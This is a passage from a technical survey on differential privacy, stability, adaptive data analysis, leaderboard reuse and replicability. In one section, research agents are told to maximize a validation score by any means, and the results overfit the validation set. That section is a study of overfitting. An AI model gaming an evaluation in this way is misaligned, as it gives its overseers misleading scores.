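for any δ′ > 0. For 10,000 algorithms with ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, ε_total is about 6.3, compared with 100 from simple addition. Composition with a total that grows more slowly than k is also one of the four axioms from which *Differential privacy from axioms* derives an equivalent of the definition.

**Group privacy.** If S and S′ differ in k records, applying the definition k times along a chain of neighbouring datasets gives

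Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for a group of ten records has a multiplicative factor of 148 and an additive term of 0.0002. For twenty records, these grow to about 22,000 and 0.034. The guarantee therefore means little for groups much larger than 1/ε. This matters when one person has several records in a dataset, or when a family's records reveal the same genetic condition.

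### Training a model with gradient descent

For regularized convex learning, replacing one record moves the minimizer by at most 2L/(λn), so adding noise to the final parameters is enough for differential privacy. No useful bound of this kind is known for neural networks. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds noise at each training step.

1. Select each record independently with probability q.
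2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each selected record, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected number of selected records.
4. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the record is. Random selection also reduces the ε of each step to roughly q times its original value, because a step that doesn't use a record reveals nothing about it.

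To bound the total privacy loss over thousands of steps, Abadi and colleagues track the moments of the logarithm of the probability ratio. These add up from step to step, and they convert the total into a value of ε for the chosen δ. In their example, q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵, and training runs for 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes over the data. Their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, whereas advanced composition gives 9.34 for the same training run. The corresponding factors e^ε are 3.5 and about 11,000. A reported ε is an upper bound on what a model reveals, so a large value may reflect a weak proof even when the model reveals little.

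The guarantee holds against an observer who sees the final parameters and controls all the other training records. Engineers have since used this method to train language models, with some loss of accuracy.

### Privacy implies uniform stability

Let the loss lie in [0,1] and fix a test record z. The expected value of a random number in [0,1] is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the number is at least t. For each t, the models whose loss on z is at least t form a set of outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to that set:

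E[ℓ(A(S), z)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[ℓ(A(S), z) ≥ t] dt

≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε Pr[ℓ(A(S′), z) ≥ t] + δ) dt

= e^ε E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] + δ.

Subtracting E[ℓ(A(S′), z)], which is at most 1, shows that the two expected losses differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Exchanging S and S′ gives the same bound in the other direction. A is therefore uniformly stable with

γ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ,

where γ bounds the change in loss averaged over the random bits. By the replace-one identity, the expected generalization gap has the same bound. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe this result as folklore. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) states the pure version, and simplifies it to 2ε for ε up to 1.

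The bound is 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and it exceeds 1 when ε is above ln 2, or about 0.69. Using the definition twice gives a better one. Apply it to a set O with S on the left, and to the complement of O with S′ on the left. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] − Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

This limits the total variation distance between the output distributions, and therefore the change in expected loss. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.245 instead of 0.649. It can't be improved in general, because randomized response with ε = ln 3 attains it. The probability of answering "yes" is 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the true answer, and the difference of ½ equals the bound.

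### Uniform stability does not imply privacy

The exact mean of 100 numbers in [0,1] is uniformly stable under squared error, with γ of about 0.02. But like any deterministic algorithm whose output depends on its data, it is not differentially private for any finite ε and δ < 1. An observer who sees the mean and knows 99 of the numbers can find the last one by subtraction.

That attack requires the attacker to know a great deal already, but a small change to the algorithm, based on an example of Smith's, removes this requirement. The modified algorithm computes the mean of 100 coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and writes the tosses themselves into the decimal places from the seventh onwards. If the mean is 0.40 and the tosses begin 1, 0, 1, 1, the output begins 0.4000001011. The extra digits change the prediction by less than a millionth, so γ is still about 0.02, but anyone who sees the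 output can read the entire dataset from it.

Reading those digits is a form of post-processing that turns a stable output into a completely unstable one, because the digits change whenever the data do. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out, the earlier notions of stability from learning theory are not preserved under post-processing or adaptive composition. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of about 0.02 fixes both examples because it hides the last digits and the effect of any single toss on the first digits.

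### The same inequality with other pairs of inputs

Differential privacy compares the output distributions of one algorithm on two neighbouring datasets. Comparing other pairs of distributions gives definitions of unlearning, copyright protection and fairness.

| Aim | One distribution | The other distribution | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Models trained on S | Models trained on a neighbouring dataset | Both directions |
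| Unlearning | Models trained on S and then made to forget a record | Models trained without that record | Both directions |
| Near access-freeness | A model's responses to a prompt | Responses of a model trained without a given work | One direction |
| Individual fairness | Decisions about one person | Decisions about a similar person | Both directions |

**Unlearning.** European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and retraining a large model for each request is expensive. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) distinguish exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the record, from approximate unlearning, which only requires the two results to be statistically close. The approximate condition is usually the (ε, δ) inequality for the pair in the table. One way to unlearn exactly is to split the data into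 shards, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the model whose shard contained the record, though splitting the data can make predictions worse.

A privately trained model satisfies the approximate unlearning condition with no further work, because it hardly depends on any single record. Sosnin and colleagues note that private training often reduces performance excessively. The guarantee weakens with each deletion request. If a model trained with ε = 0.1 is left unchanged after 50 requests, group privacy only guarantees that the probability of any outcome is within a factor of e⁵, or about 148, of its probability under retraining.

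A model can unlearn a record without keeping it private. Suppose the model is the mean of 100 numbers, which is 0.40. Deleting a 1 and updating the mean gives (40 − 1)/99 ≈ 0.394, the same as computing it from the other 99 numbers, so the 1 has been unlearned. But an observer who sees both means can calculate that the deleted number was 1. The unlearning condition applies only to the model after deletion, so it doesn't protect against someone who kept the earlier model. Nor does it cover other records that contain the same information.

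**Copyright.** Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a set of "safe" models, one for each copyrighted work and trained without that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every work, it is at most 2^k times as likely as the work's safe model to give any particular response. It is then also at most 2^k times as likely to give a response substantially similar to the work. If the safe model would reproduce a passage by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k = 20, the model reproduces it with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

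This condition applies to a single model's responses, not to the distribution over models. A network whose weights contain all its training data can satisfy the condition if it never outputs that data. The condition also doesn't require noise. Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each response a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. For any given work, the safe model is the one trained on the half without it. If the two models' responses to a prompt are a total variation distance of ½ apart, then k = 1 for that prompt.

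Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this can still allow verbatim copying. Suppose a prompt describes only the ideas in a book, which copyright doesn't protect, and the model that saw the book always responds with the book's text. The model that didn't see it produces that text with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the text and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the book with certainty. The definition still holds for this prompt, but only with k = 100. Cohen also constructs models that satisfy the condition with an arbitrarily small k for every prompt but leak a little of the data in each response, so a user can reconstruct all of it with enough prompts. Near access-freeness has no composition rule to limit the total leakage across prompts.

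Cohen's alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. If each copyrighted work appears in at most one training record, either directly or through a derivative, then differentially private training with a negligible δ keeps the probability of copying to at most about e^ε βN, where β is the user's probability of copying without the model's help and N is the number of copyrighted works in the data. With ε = 1 and N = 200,000, keeping this bound to 0.1% requires a β of about two in a billion. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, and considers the result mostly theoretical because of the factor N.

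Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object to any use of stability as a test for infringement. Copyright law allows, and even encourages, authors to borrow ideas and facts, and it permits parody, quotation and other fair uses of protected text. A stability condition restricts all of these. It can also miss real copying, since a model that wasn't trained on a novel may have been trained on another work that reproduces parts of it. Cohen replies that the definitions are meant to limit risk, not to replace the law. That answers the first objection, because a condition stricter than the law makes a model less useful but doesn't expose anyone to liability. It doesn't answer the second, because copies in other works undermine the guarantee itself, and finding them all in a large model's training data is impractical.

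**Individual fairness.** *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) applies the idea to decisions about people. A decision rule assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and is fair if the distance between any two people's distributions is at most the distance between the people. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and total variation measures the distance between distributions, their chances of approval can differ by at most ten percentage points. Pure differential privacy is the special case in which datasets replace people, the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and the distance between distributions is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

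*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the definition assumes someone has already decided how similar any two people are for the task. Counting the records that differ is a natural measure for datasets, but there is no equally obvious measure for people. Ignoring sensitive attributes is too permissive, because other attributes, such as zip codes, can be closely correlated with them. A lender can satisfy the condition by refusing everyone. If the measure relies on credit scores that past discrimination has lowered, a rule can also satisfy the condition and still continue that discrimination.

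## Asking many questions of the same data

Analysts usually ask a dataset more than one question. They look at a few averages, use them to choose a model, test it on the same records and adjust it. An adaptive query is a question that depends on earlier answers from the same dataset. The usual error bounds assume that the analyst chose every question before drawing the data, so they don't cover adaptive queries.

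A statistical query is the average of a function with values in [0,1], such as a classifier's accuracy. A query q has average q(S) over the dataset S of n records and q(D) over the population D. If an analyst fixes k queries in advance, then with probability at least 1 − β every q(S) lies within √(ln(2k/β)/(2n)) of q(D). This follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent numbers in [0,1] strays from its mean, to each query. With 10,000 records, 1,000 queries and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.023.

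### One adaptive question is enough

Suppose the labels of 10,000 records are fair coin tosses. Every classifier then has a true accuracy of 50%, but an analyst can still produce one that seems much more accurate.

1. Make 1,000 classifiers that each label every possible input at random, and ask for their accuracies on the sample. By chance, these differ from 50% by 0.4 percentage points on average.
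2. Reverse each classifier that scored below 50%. The average accuracy on the sample is now 50.4%.
3. Combine the classifiers by majority vote, and ask for the accuracy of the result.

On any one record, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is therefore right on about 60% of the sample but only 50% of new records. When k is much smaller than n, the false advantage is about (1/π)√(k/n).

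The analyst could have written down the first 1,000 queries before seeing any data, and their answers are all accurate to within 0.023 with 95% confidence. Only the last query is adaptive, and its answer is wrong by 0.10. Smith points out that two queries are enough if the first answer encodes the dataset in its low-order digits, because the analyst can then use the second to ask what share of the records belongs to that dataset.

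Uniform stability doesn't prevent this. Each answer is a mean, and replacing one record changes it by at most 0.0001. But the analyst decides whether to reverse a classifier based on which side of 50% the answer falls. If a classifier is right on exactly 5,000 records, replacing one record can reverse all its votes and greatly change the analyst's next question.

A differentially private algorithm has to hide a change to any one record from every later computation. Dwork and colleagues treat the analyst and the algorithm that answers the queries as a single algorithm, whose output is the transcript of questions and answers. If each answer is private, composition bounds the ε of the transcript. The analyst computes the next query from the transcript alone, so by post-processing that query is also private and is therefore unlikely to fit the sample much better than the population.

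Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every answer lowers the majority vote's accuracy on the sample from 60% to 54.5%. The accuracies of the random classifiers vary by only 0.005, so the noise often leads the analyst to reverse the wrong ones. The noise also makes the answers less precise. With 95% probability, the largest of the 1,001 noise terms is at most about 0.04.

### The transfer theorem

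An algorithm is (α, β)-accurate on the sample if, with probability at least 1 − β, all its answers are within α of the corresponding q(S). The transfer theorem converts this into accuracy on the population. In the version by Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, the algorithm is also (ε, δ)-differentially private over the whole interaction. Then for every analyst and all c, d > 0, every answer is within

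α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of q(D), with probability at least 1 − β/c − δ/d. For example, if α = 0.05, ε = 0.03, β = δ = 0.0001 and c = d = 0.005, every answer is within 0.096 of the truth with probability at least 96%.

Both conditions are necessary. Exact answers are accurate on the sample but not private, and an algorithm that answers ½ to everything is private but inaccurate. The theorem covers only the population the records came from. It does not help if the score measures the wrong thing, as can happen when developers over-optimize a reward model, which scores a language model's responses.

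**The monitor argument.** Dwork and colleagues proved the first transfer theorem, and Bassily and colleagues found a simpler proof with a better rate. Suppose an interaction produces, with probability above β, a query whose sample average is far from its population average. Imagine running the interaction on about 1/β independent datasets. A "monitor" algorithm, which has access to the population, takes all the transcripts and outputs the query with the largest gap, together with the dataset it came from.

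At least one of the runs fails with probability above 63%, so the monitor usually finds a large gap. But the monitor's choice is also private, because it depends on the datasets only through private transcripts. The expected gap is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + δ/β, which is a contradiction if ε and δ/β are both small. The monitor can be given the population because it exists only in the proof. Feldman and Vondrák later adapted the argument for their 2018 bound on uniformly stable algorithms.

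Jung and colleagues replace the monitor with a resampling argument. They imagine discarding the dataset once the interaction is over and drawing another from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of datasets given the transcript. The pair of dataset and transcript has the same distribution as before, so the answers must be accurate on the new dataset too. Since the algorithm gave its answers before the new dataset was drawn, they can be accurate on it only if they are close to the posterior means of the queries, and this holds whether or not the algorithm is private.

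Privacy then keeps the posterior means close to the population values. In the pure case, let x be a possible value of a record chosen at random from the dataset. By Bayes' rule, seeing the transcript multiplies the probability of x by at most e^ε. The posterior mean of any query q is therefore at most e^ε q(D), which exceeds q(D) by at most e^ε − 1. The same argument applied to 1 − q gives the lower bound.

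In the coin-toss example, the second step fails. Anyone who knows the 1,000 exact accuracies expects the majority vote to score about 60% on the sample, so 60% is close to the posterior mean. But the posterior mean is 10 points away from the population value.

### How many records k queries need

Answering k adaptive queries to within α requires a sample of order k/α² if the answers are exact averages or if each query uses a fresh part of the data. Bassily and colleagues show that with noisy answers, a sample of order √k/α² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

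The constants matter at realistic sizes. The table gives the number of records that guarantees errors of at most 0.1 on all k queries with 95% confidence. The middle column uses Hoeffding's inequality on separate parts of the data, and the last uses Jung and colleagues' bound for Gaussian noise.

| Queries | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, fresh data for each | Adaptive, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
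| 100 | 415 | 41,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6,450,000 | 930,000 |

Adding noise becomes worthwhile only at several hundred queries, and earlier proofs of the theorem put the crossover at much larger datasets. In the coin-toss example, with 10,000 records, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, even though noise does weaken that attack.

Other methods need a sample size that grows more slowly with k. A method by Dwork and colleagues needs only on the order of r log k/α² records if the analyst works in r rounds and each query depends only on answers from earlier rounds. The coin-toss analyst works in two rounds. Other algorithms need a sample size that grows only with log k for any analyst, but their running time is proportional to the number of possible records, which is 2^d for d-bit records.

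No efficient algorithm can do much better than √k against every analyst. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient algorithm with n records can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches the noisy-answer method when α is constant. Both results assume that d grows faster than log n and that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

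The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace pirated films. A distributor marks each customer's copy differently, so that if several customers splice their copies together, the distributor can still identify at least one of them from the marks. In the attack, the records are the customers, and each query assigns a 0 or 1 to every possible record. Encryption hides the query's value on records the algorithm does not hold. The algorithm must give answers that fit the records it does hold, and after about n² answers the analyst can identify one of them. Hardt and Ullman's analyst repeats this about n times, leaving out the records already found, for a total of about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that identifies nearly all the records with on the order of n² queries in total. The analyst can then easily ask a question on which the sample misrepresents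 the population.

This analyst knows the population and is trying to cause an error, so the result is a poor model of ordinary research. When d is of order n² or more, the limit holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genetic studies, which often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. For small α, a gap remains between the best lower bound on n, of order √k/α, and the upper bound, of order √k/α².

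### Limiting information instead

Privacy limits what the answers reveal about each record. Limiting the total amount of information also prevents overfitting. Suppose that a model depends on the test set only through a message, and that there are N possible messages, fixed in advance. At most N models can then arise. The bound for queries fixed in advance applies to all of them at once, so with probability 1 − β the chosen model's test error is within

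√(ln(2N/β)/(2n))

of its true error. It doesn't matter how the analyst chose the message.

The coin-toss analyst uses one bit for each of the 1,000 classifiers to decide whether to reverse it, so N = 2^1000. With 10,000 records, the bound is 0.19 and the actual error is 0.10. If the analyst used only ten bits, the bound would be 0.023.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, an output changes the distribution of datasets, in KL divergence. If the output has mutual information I with the dataset, the expected gap for a loss in [0,1] is at most √(I/(2n)). As Jung and colleagues note, a bound on mutual information is a weaker assumption than privacy and gives a weaker conclusion, which concerns only the average gap. For example, an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset in one run out of 100 and nothing in the others reveals little on average, but in that one run it permits any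 amount of overfitting.

Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, ask how far one can relax privacy without losing validity. They define an answer's stability loss as the total variation distance between the distributions of a randomly chosen record before and after someone sees the answer. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-local statistically stable if, for every set of possible answers, the probability of the set times the amount by which its average loss exceeds ε is at most δ. Answers with a loss well above ε must therefore be rare.

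This condition still holds under post-processing and adaptive composition. For algorithms that are accurate on the sample, it is sufficient for accuracy on the population. It is also necessary if the analyst may ask one more question. If an answer has a loss of 0.2, the analyst can ask what share of records belongs to the set whose probability has risen. The expected share in the sample is then 0.2 above the share in the population, so no answer can be close to both.

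The condition is weaker than differential privacy, which protects every record, because valid answers only require protecting a typical one. An algorithm that always publishes the first record in the dataset exposes that person completely, and it isn't (ε, δ)-differentially private for any useful δ. But it changes the distribution of a randomly chosen record by at most 1/n, so it does almost no harm to later analyses.

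### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions rank entrants by their scores on a hidden test set, and entrants use those scores to improve their next submissions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) observe that a leaderboard needs to be accurate only about the best submission so far. Their algorithm publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a step η, only if it beats the previous best by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

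Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can change only about 1/η times. A list of when these changes happened and what the new scores were describes all the feedback from k submissions. The list takes on the order of (1/η) log(k/η) bits, and the counting argument above then bounds the error. The best choice of η gives a leaderboard error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The bound avoids the n² barrier because the algorithm doesn't have to estimate the accuracy of every submission.

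With η = 0.02, the coin-toss attack usually fails. The first random classifier scores about 50%, and the chance that any of the other 999 exceeds 52% is about 3%. The analyst therefore receives the same number every time and cannot tell which classifiers to reverse. When Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the ranking was very close to Kaggle's.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an entrant with unlimited accounts can get around the Ladder by using a new account for each submission. It also notes that a leaderboard error of 0.01 requires about a million test records, which few competitions have. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds noise to the comparisons and the published scores. The transfer theorem then reduces the error bound to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. If constants are also ignored, an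 error of 0.01 requires 100,000 records, compared with about 10,000 for submissions fixed in advance.

### Reuse by people and by AI agents

Popular benchmarks seem to have withstood years of reuse better than the theory suggests. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle competitions in which final scores on unused data revealed significant overfitting, but a later study of over 100 Kaggle competitions found little. When researchers later collected new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell, but most of the improvement from one model to the next remained.

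One explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this on research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, using eight datasets that included images, language modelling and reward modelling. An "explorer" agent trained models for up to several hundred rounds and saw each model's validation score. A second agent summarized the explorer's best strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, given only the training data and this summary as its prompt, tried to reproduce the result. It beat or came within 5% of the explorer's validation performance at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. With an empty prompt, it only matched the explorer's first attempt.

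In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This one-bit version of the Ladder did at least as well as full scores on all eight datasets. Counting the possible feedback histories also bounds the error directly. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories at the seventh improvement, so with 5,000 validation records the error is at most 4.7 percentage points. A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

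Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the method fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation records and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Agents with 128-token prompts reproduced none of these 38 results and 58 of the other 64.

A developer who reuses one evaluation therefore seems to lose little by hiding the exact scores, and rebuilding a model from a short description is a practical check for overfitting. The formal guarantee for short prompts is much weaker than the experimental result. With 5,000 records and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 percentage points, and it applies to the reproduced model, not the explorer's. Both guarantees also assume that the language model was not trained on the validation data.

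Agents that modify themselves face the same problem when they keep whichever change scores best. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model propose changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, reusing the same 2,000 test records throughout. Across 30 runs, accepting the best-scoring change led to 75 false promotions, about one in five, in which the new version was no better on held-out data. Their method returns only the decision to accept or reject, and divides the permitted error probability among all possible histories of decisions. It made no false promotions. The final gains were almost identical, at 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, so the false promotions did little lasting damage in this task. They would matter more if each accepted change had a downside or a risk.

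### When there are many ways to be best

Language-model benchmarks often report several scores, such as accuracy on different tasks, and users weight them differently, so a submission that is mediocre overall can be the best for some users. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can remove the Ladder's advantage.

They study a leaderboard with d criteria that must report the best score so far under any weighting a user requests. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed d, the required test-set size grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for one score. Once d exceeds a constant times log k, the required size grows like √k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, so a fairly small number of criteria can make a leaderboard need as much test data as answering arbitrary adaptive queries.

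The Ladder works because a single best score can improve by η only a limited number of times. Suppose instead that there are two criteria, where lower is better, and that three submissions have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Under equal weights, the second beats the first by 0.4 to 0.5. If only the second criterion counts, the third beats both. A sequence like this, in which each submission beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting, can have a length exponential in d. An analyst can attach one adaptive query to each submission in the sequence by shifting all its losses slightly according to the query's value. Since the submission is the best under its weighting, the leaderboard has to reveal its score, which also reveals the answer to the query. A similar attack works even if the leaderboard names only the winner.

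Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real benchmarks. They generated thousands of random rules for choosing which of two language models answers each prompt, submitted them, and combined the successful ones by majority vote, much as in the coin-toss example. The leaderboard showed only new records if the benchmark had a single score, but if it had several, the leaderboard showed a submission's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table shows the 90th percentile of the largest gap between published and held-out scores, in percentage points, and how often the final rule ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data.

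| Benchmark | Gap, several scores | Gap, one score | False winner, several scores | False winner, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes similar errors. A single score also produced false winners in more than half the trials on three of the benchmarks. Still, the good record of single-score benchmarks is weak evidence about what happens when a developer tunes a model against a panel of capability and safety scores.

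Such a developer can reveal fewer scores or require a larger improvement before revealing one. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point cut the rate of false winners to 67% when several scores were revealed and to 8% when only one was. Larger margins reduce the rate further but also hide real improvements. Fresh data is a more reliable check. The final rule did not rank first on the held-out records in any of the 250 trials on each benchmark.

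## Getting the same output from a fresh sample: replicability and the equivalence theorems

A fresh sample is also the standard test of a scientific finding, and many findings fail it. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, cite a survey of 1,500 researchers in which 70% had tried and failed to replicate someone else's result. They propose a stability condition that makes replication a property of the algorithm. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution D,

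Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples from D, and r is a string of random bits that both runs use. A research team can publish its method together with r, and another team can then run the method on new data and expect exactly the same output. Impagliazzo and colleagues originally called this property reproducibility, a word that now usually refers to repeating an analysis on the same data.

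### A replicable estimate of a coin's bias

Suppose we estimate the probability that a coin lands heads by the fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses. For a fair coin, this estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.005, but two independent samples give exactly the same estimate less than 1% of the time.

Rounding the fraction makes agreement more likely. The algorithm can divide the line into cells of width 0.1 and output the midpoint of the cell that contains the fraction. But if the cell boundaries are fixed and one of them is 0.45, rounding fails for a coin with p = 0.45. Each sample's fraction is about equally likely to fall on either side of that boundary, so two runs disagree about half the time, however many tosses they use.

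Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore shift the whole grid by a random amount, which both runs read from r. If the two fractions are a distance d apart, a boundary falls between them with probability d/0.1. For a fair coin the average distance is 0.0056, so the runs disagree with probability 5.6%. For any other coin the probability is lower. But rounding adds an error of up to 0.05, ten times the standard deviation of the original estimate.

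The probability of disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 1% with the same grid takes about 320,000 tosses. No other method can do much better. Distinguishing a coin with p ≥ ½ + τ from one with p ≤ ½ − τ normally takes on the order of 1/τ² tosses, but Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a ρ-replicable algorithm needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²).

Two runs that don't share random bits cannot achieve this reliability. For any accurate estimator, the probability that the estimate is below ½ is close to 1 when p = 0 and close to 0 when p = 1. This probability varies continuously with p, so it is exactly ½ for some coin. Two independent runs on that coin produce different estimates at least half the time.

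A replicable algorithm also generalizes. Once its random string r is fixed, it outputs the same model for nearly every sample, so the model is almost as independent of the data as one chosen in advance.

### Definitions that don't mention shared bits

The fresh-sample form of TV-stability requires the average total variation distance between A(S) and A(S′) to be at most ρ. In the coin example, the random shift spreads the output uniformly within 0.05 of the observed fraction. If two observed fractions differ by d, the total variation distance between their output distributions is d/0.1, so the average is again 5.6%.

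Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* that TV-stability depends only on the output distributions, whereas replicability also depends on how the algorithm uses its random bits. For example, suppose the coin algorithm computes a number from the tosses, adds it to the shift in r, and wraps the result to stay within one cell width. The shift is still uniform for every dataset, so the output distributions are unchanged. But two runs with the same r now use different grids and almost never agree.

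Global stability requires exact agreement without shared bits. A is globally stable with parameter η if, for every D, there is some model that A outputs with probability at least η. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, show that η often has to be small. If a learner must handle every possible labelling of 100 inputs, the best achievable η is 1/100. They also show that an η of 1/L is achievable exactly when some learner nearly always outputs one of L models, from a list that depends on D but not on the sample. With shared bits, two runs of a learner for the same 100 inputs, each on a fresh sample, can output the same model 99% of the time.

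Perfect generalization replaces the neighbouring dataset in differential privacy with the population. An algorithm is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing if for every D there is a distribution Sim over outputs such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample S, every set O of outputs satisfies

e^(−ε)(Pr[Sim ∈ O] − δ) ≤ Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[Sim ∈ O] + δ.

Since Sim depends on D but not on S, the output reveals little about the sample that isn't already true of the population. The one-way version requires only the right-hand inequality.

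### Converting one kind of algorithm into another

Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, show how to turn an algorithm with one of these properties into an algorithm for the same task that has another. The table gives the number of records the new algorithm needs when the original uses n. It omits constants, logarithmic factors in n and ρ, and the dependence on the probability of a wrong answer.

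| From | To | Records needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-replicable | (ε, δ)-differentially private | n log(1/δ)/ε | Run on many separate parts and privately select a common output |
| Differentially private with constant ε and very small δ | ρ-replicable | n²/ρ² | Run on a random subset, then use correlated sampling |
| Perfectly generalizing | Replicable | n | Correlated sampling |
| 0.01-replicable | (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing | n/ε² | Run with several strings of bits and select with the exponential mechanism |

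A replicable algorithm can be made private by splitting the data into parts of n records and running the algorithm on each part with the same random bits. Most of the outputs are then identical. Changing one record affects only one part, and so only one output, which lets a differentially private selection method safely pick an output that occurs often. The number of parts needed is on the order of log(1/δ)/ε, which is about 28 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so the private algorithm needs at least a few dozen times as much data as the replicable one.

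Two fresh samples of size m can differ in every record, so group privacy allows the output probabilities of an ε-differentially private algorithm to differ by a factor of up to e^(mε). But when the records are random, their effects partly cancel, as in advanced composition, and the typical exponent is about ε√m. Similar outputs on fresh samples therefore require an ε of about ρ/√m.

Adding Laplace noise to the mean of 10,000 coin tosses illustrates the difference. Noise with a scale of 0.0002 gives ε = 0.5, but the means of two samples typically differ by many times this scale, so the two output distributions barely overlap. Noise with a scale of 0.05 gives ε = 0.002, and the output distributions on two fresh samples differ by only about 5% in total variation.

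If an algorithm takes n records, running it on a random n of m records reduces its ε to about n/m. Setting n/m equal to ρ/√m gives m = n²/ρ², the sample size in the table.

The remaining step, **correlated sampling**, makes two runs with similar output distributions likely to give the same output. Both runs read the same endless list of pairs (y, t) from r, where y is a random possible output and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Each run outputs the first y whose t is no larger than the probability that its own distribution gives to y. Each run's output then follows its own distribution, and two runs whose distributions are a distance v apart disagree with probability at most 2v/(1 + v). For v = 0.05, that is about 9.5%. The method needs a finite set of possible outputs and typically examines about as many pairs as there are outputs in the set, so it can be extremely slow when the set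 is large.

The quadratic increase in sample size is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose each record contains one toss of each of d coins, and the task is to estimate all d biases. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the two stable cases, this takes log d records with no stability condition, √d with differential privacy, and d with replicability or perfect generalization. For 10,000 coins, that is about 9, 100 and 10,000 records.

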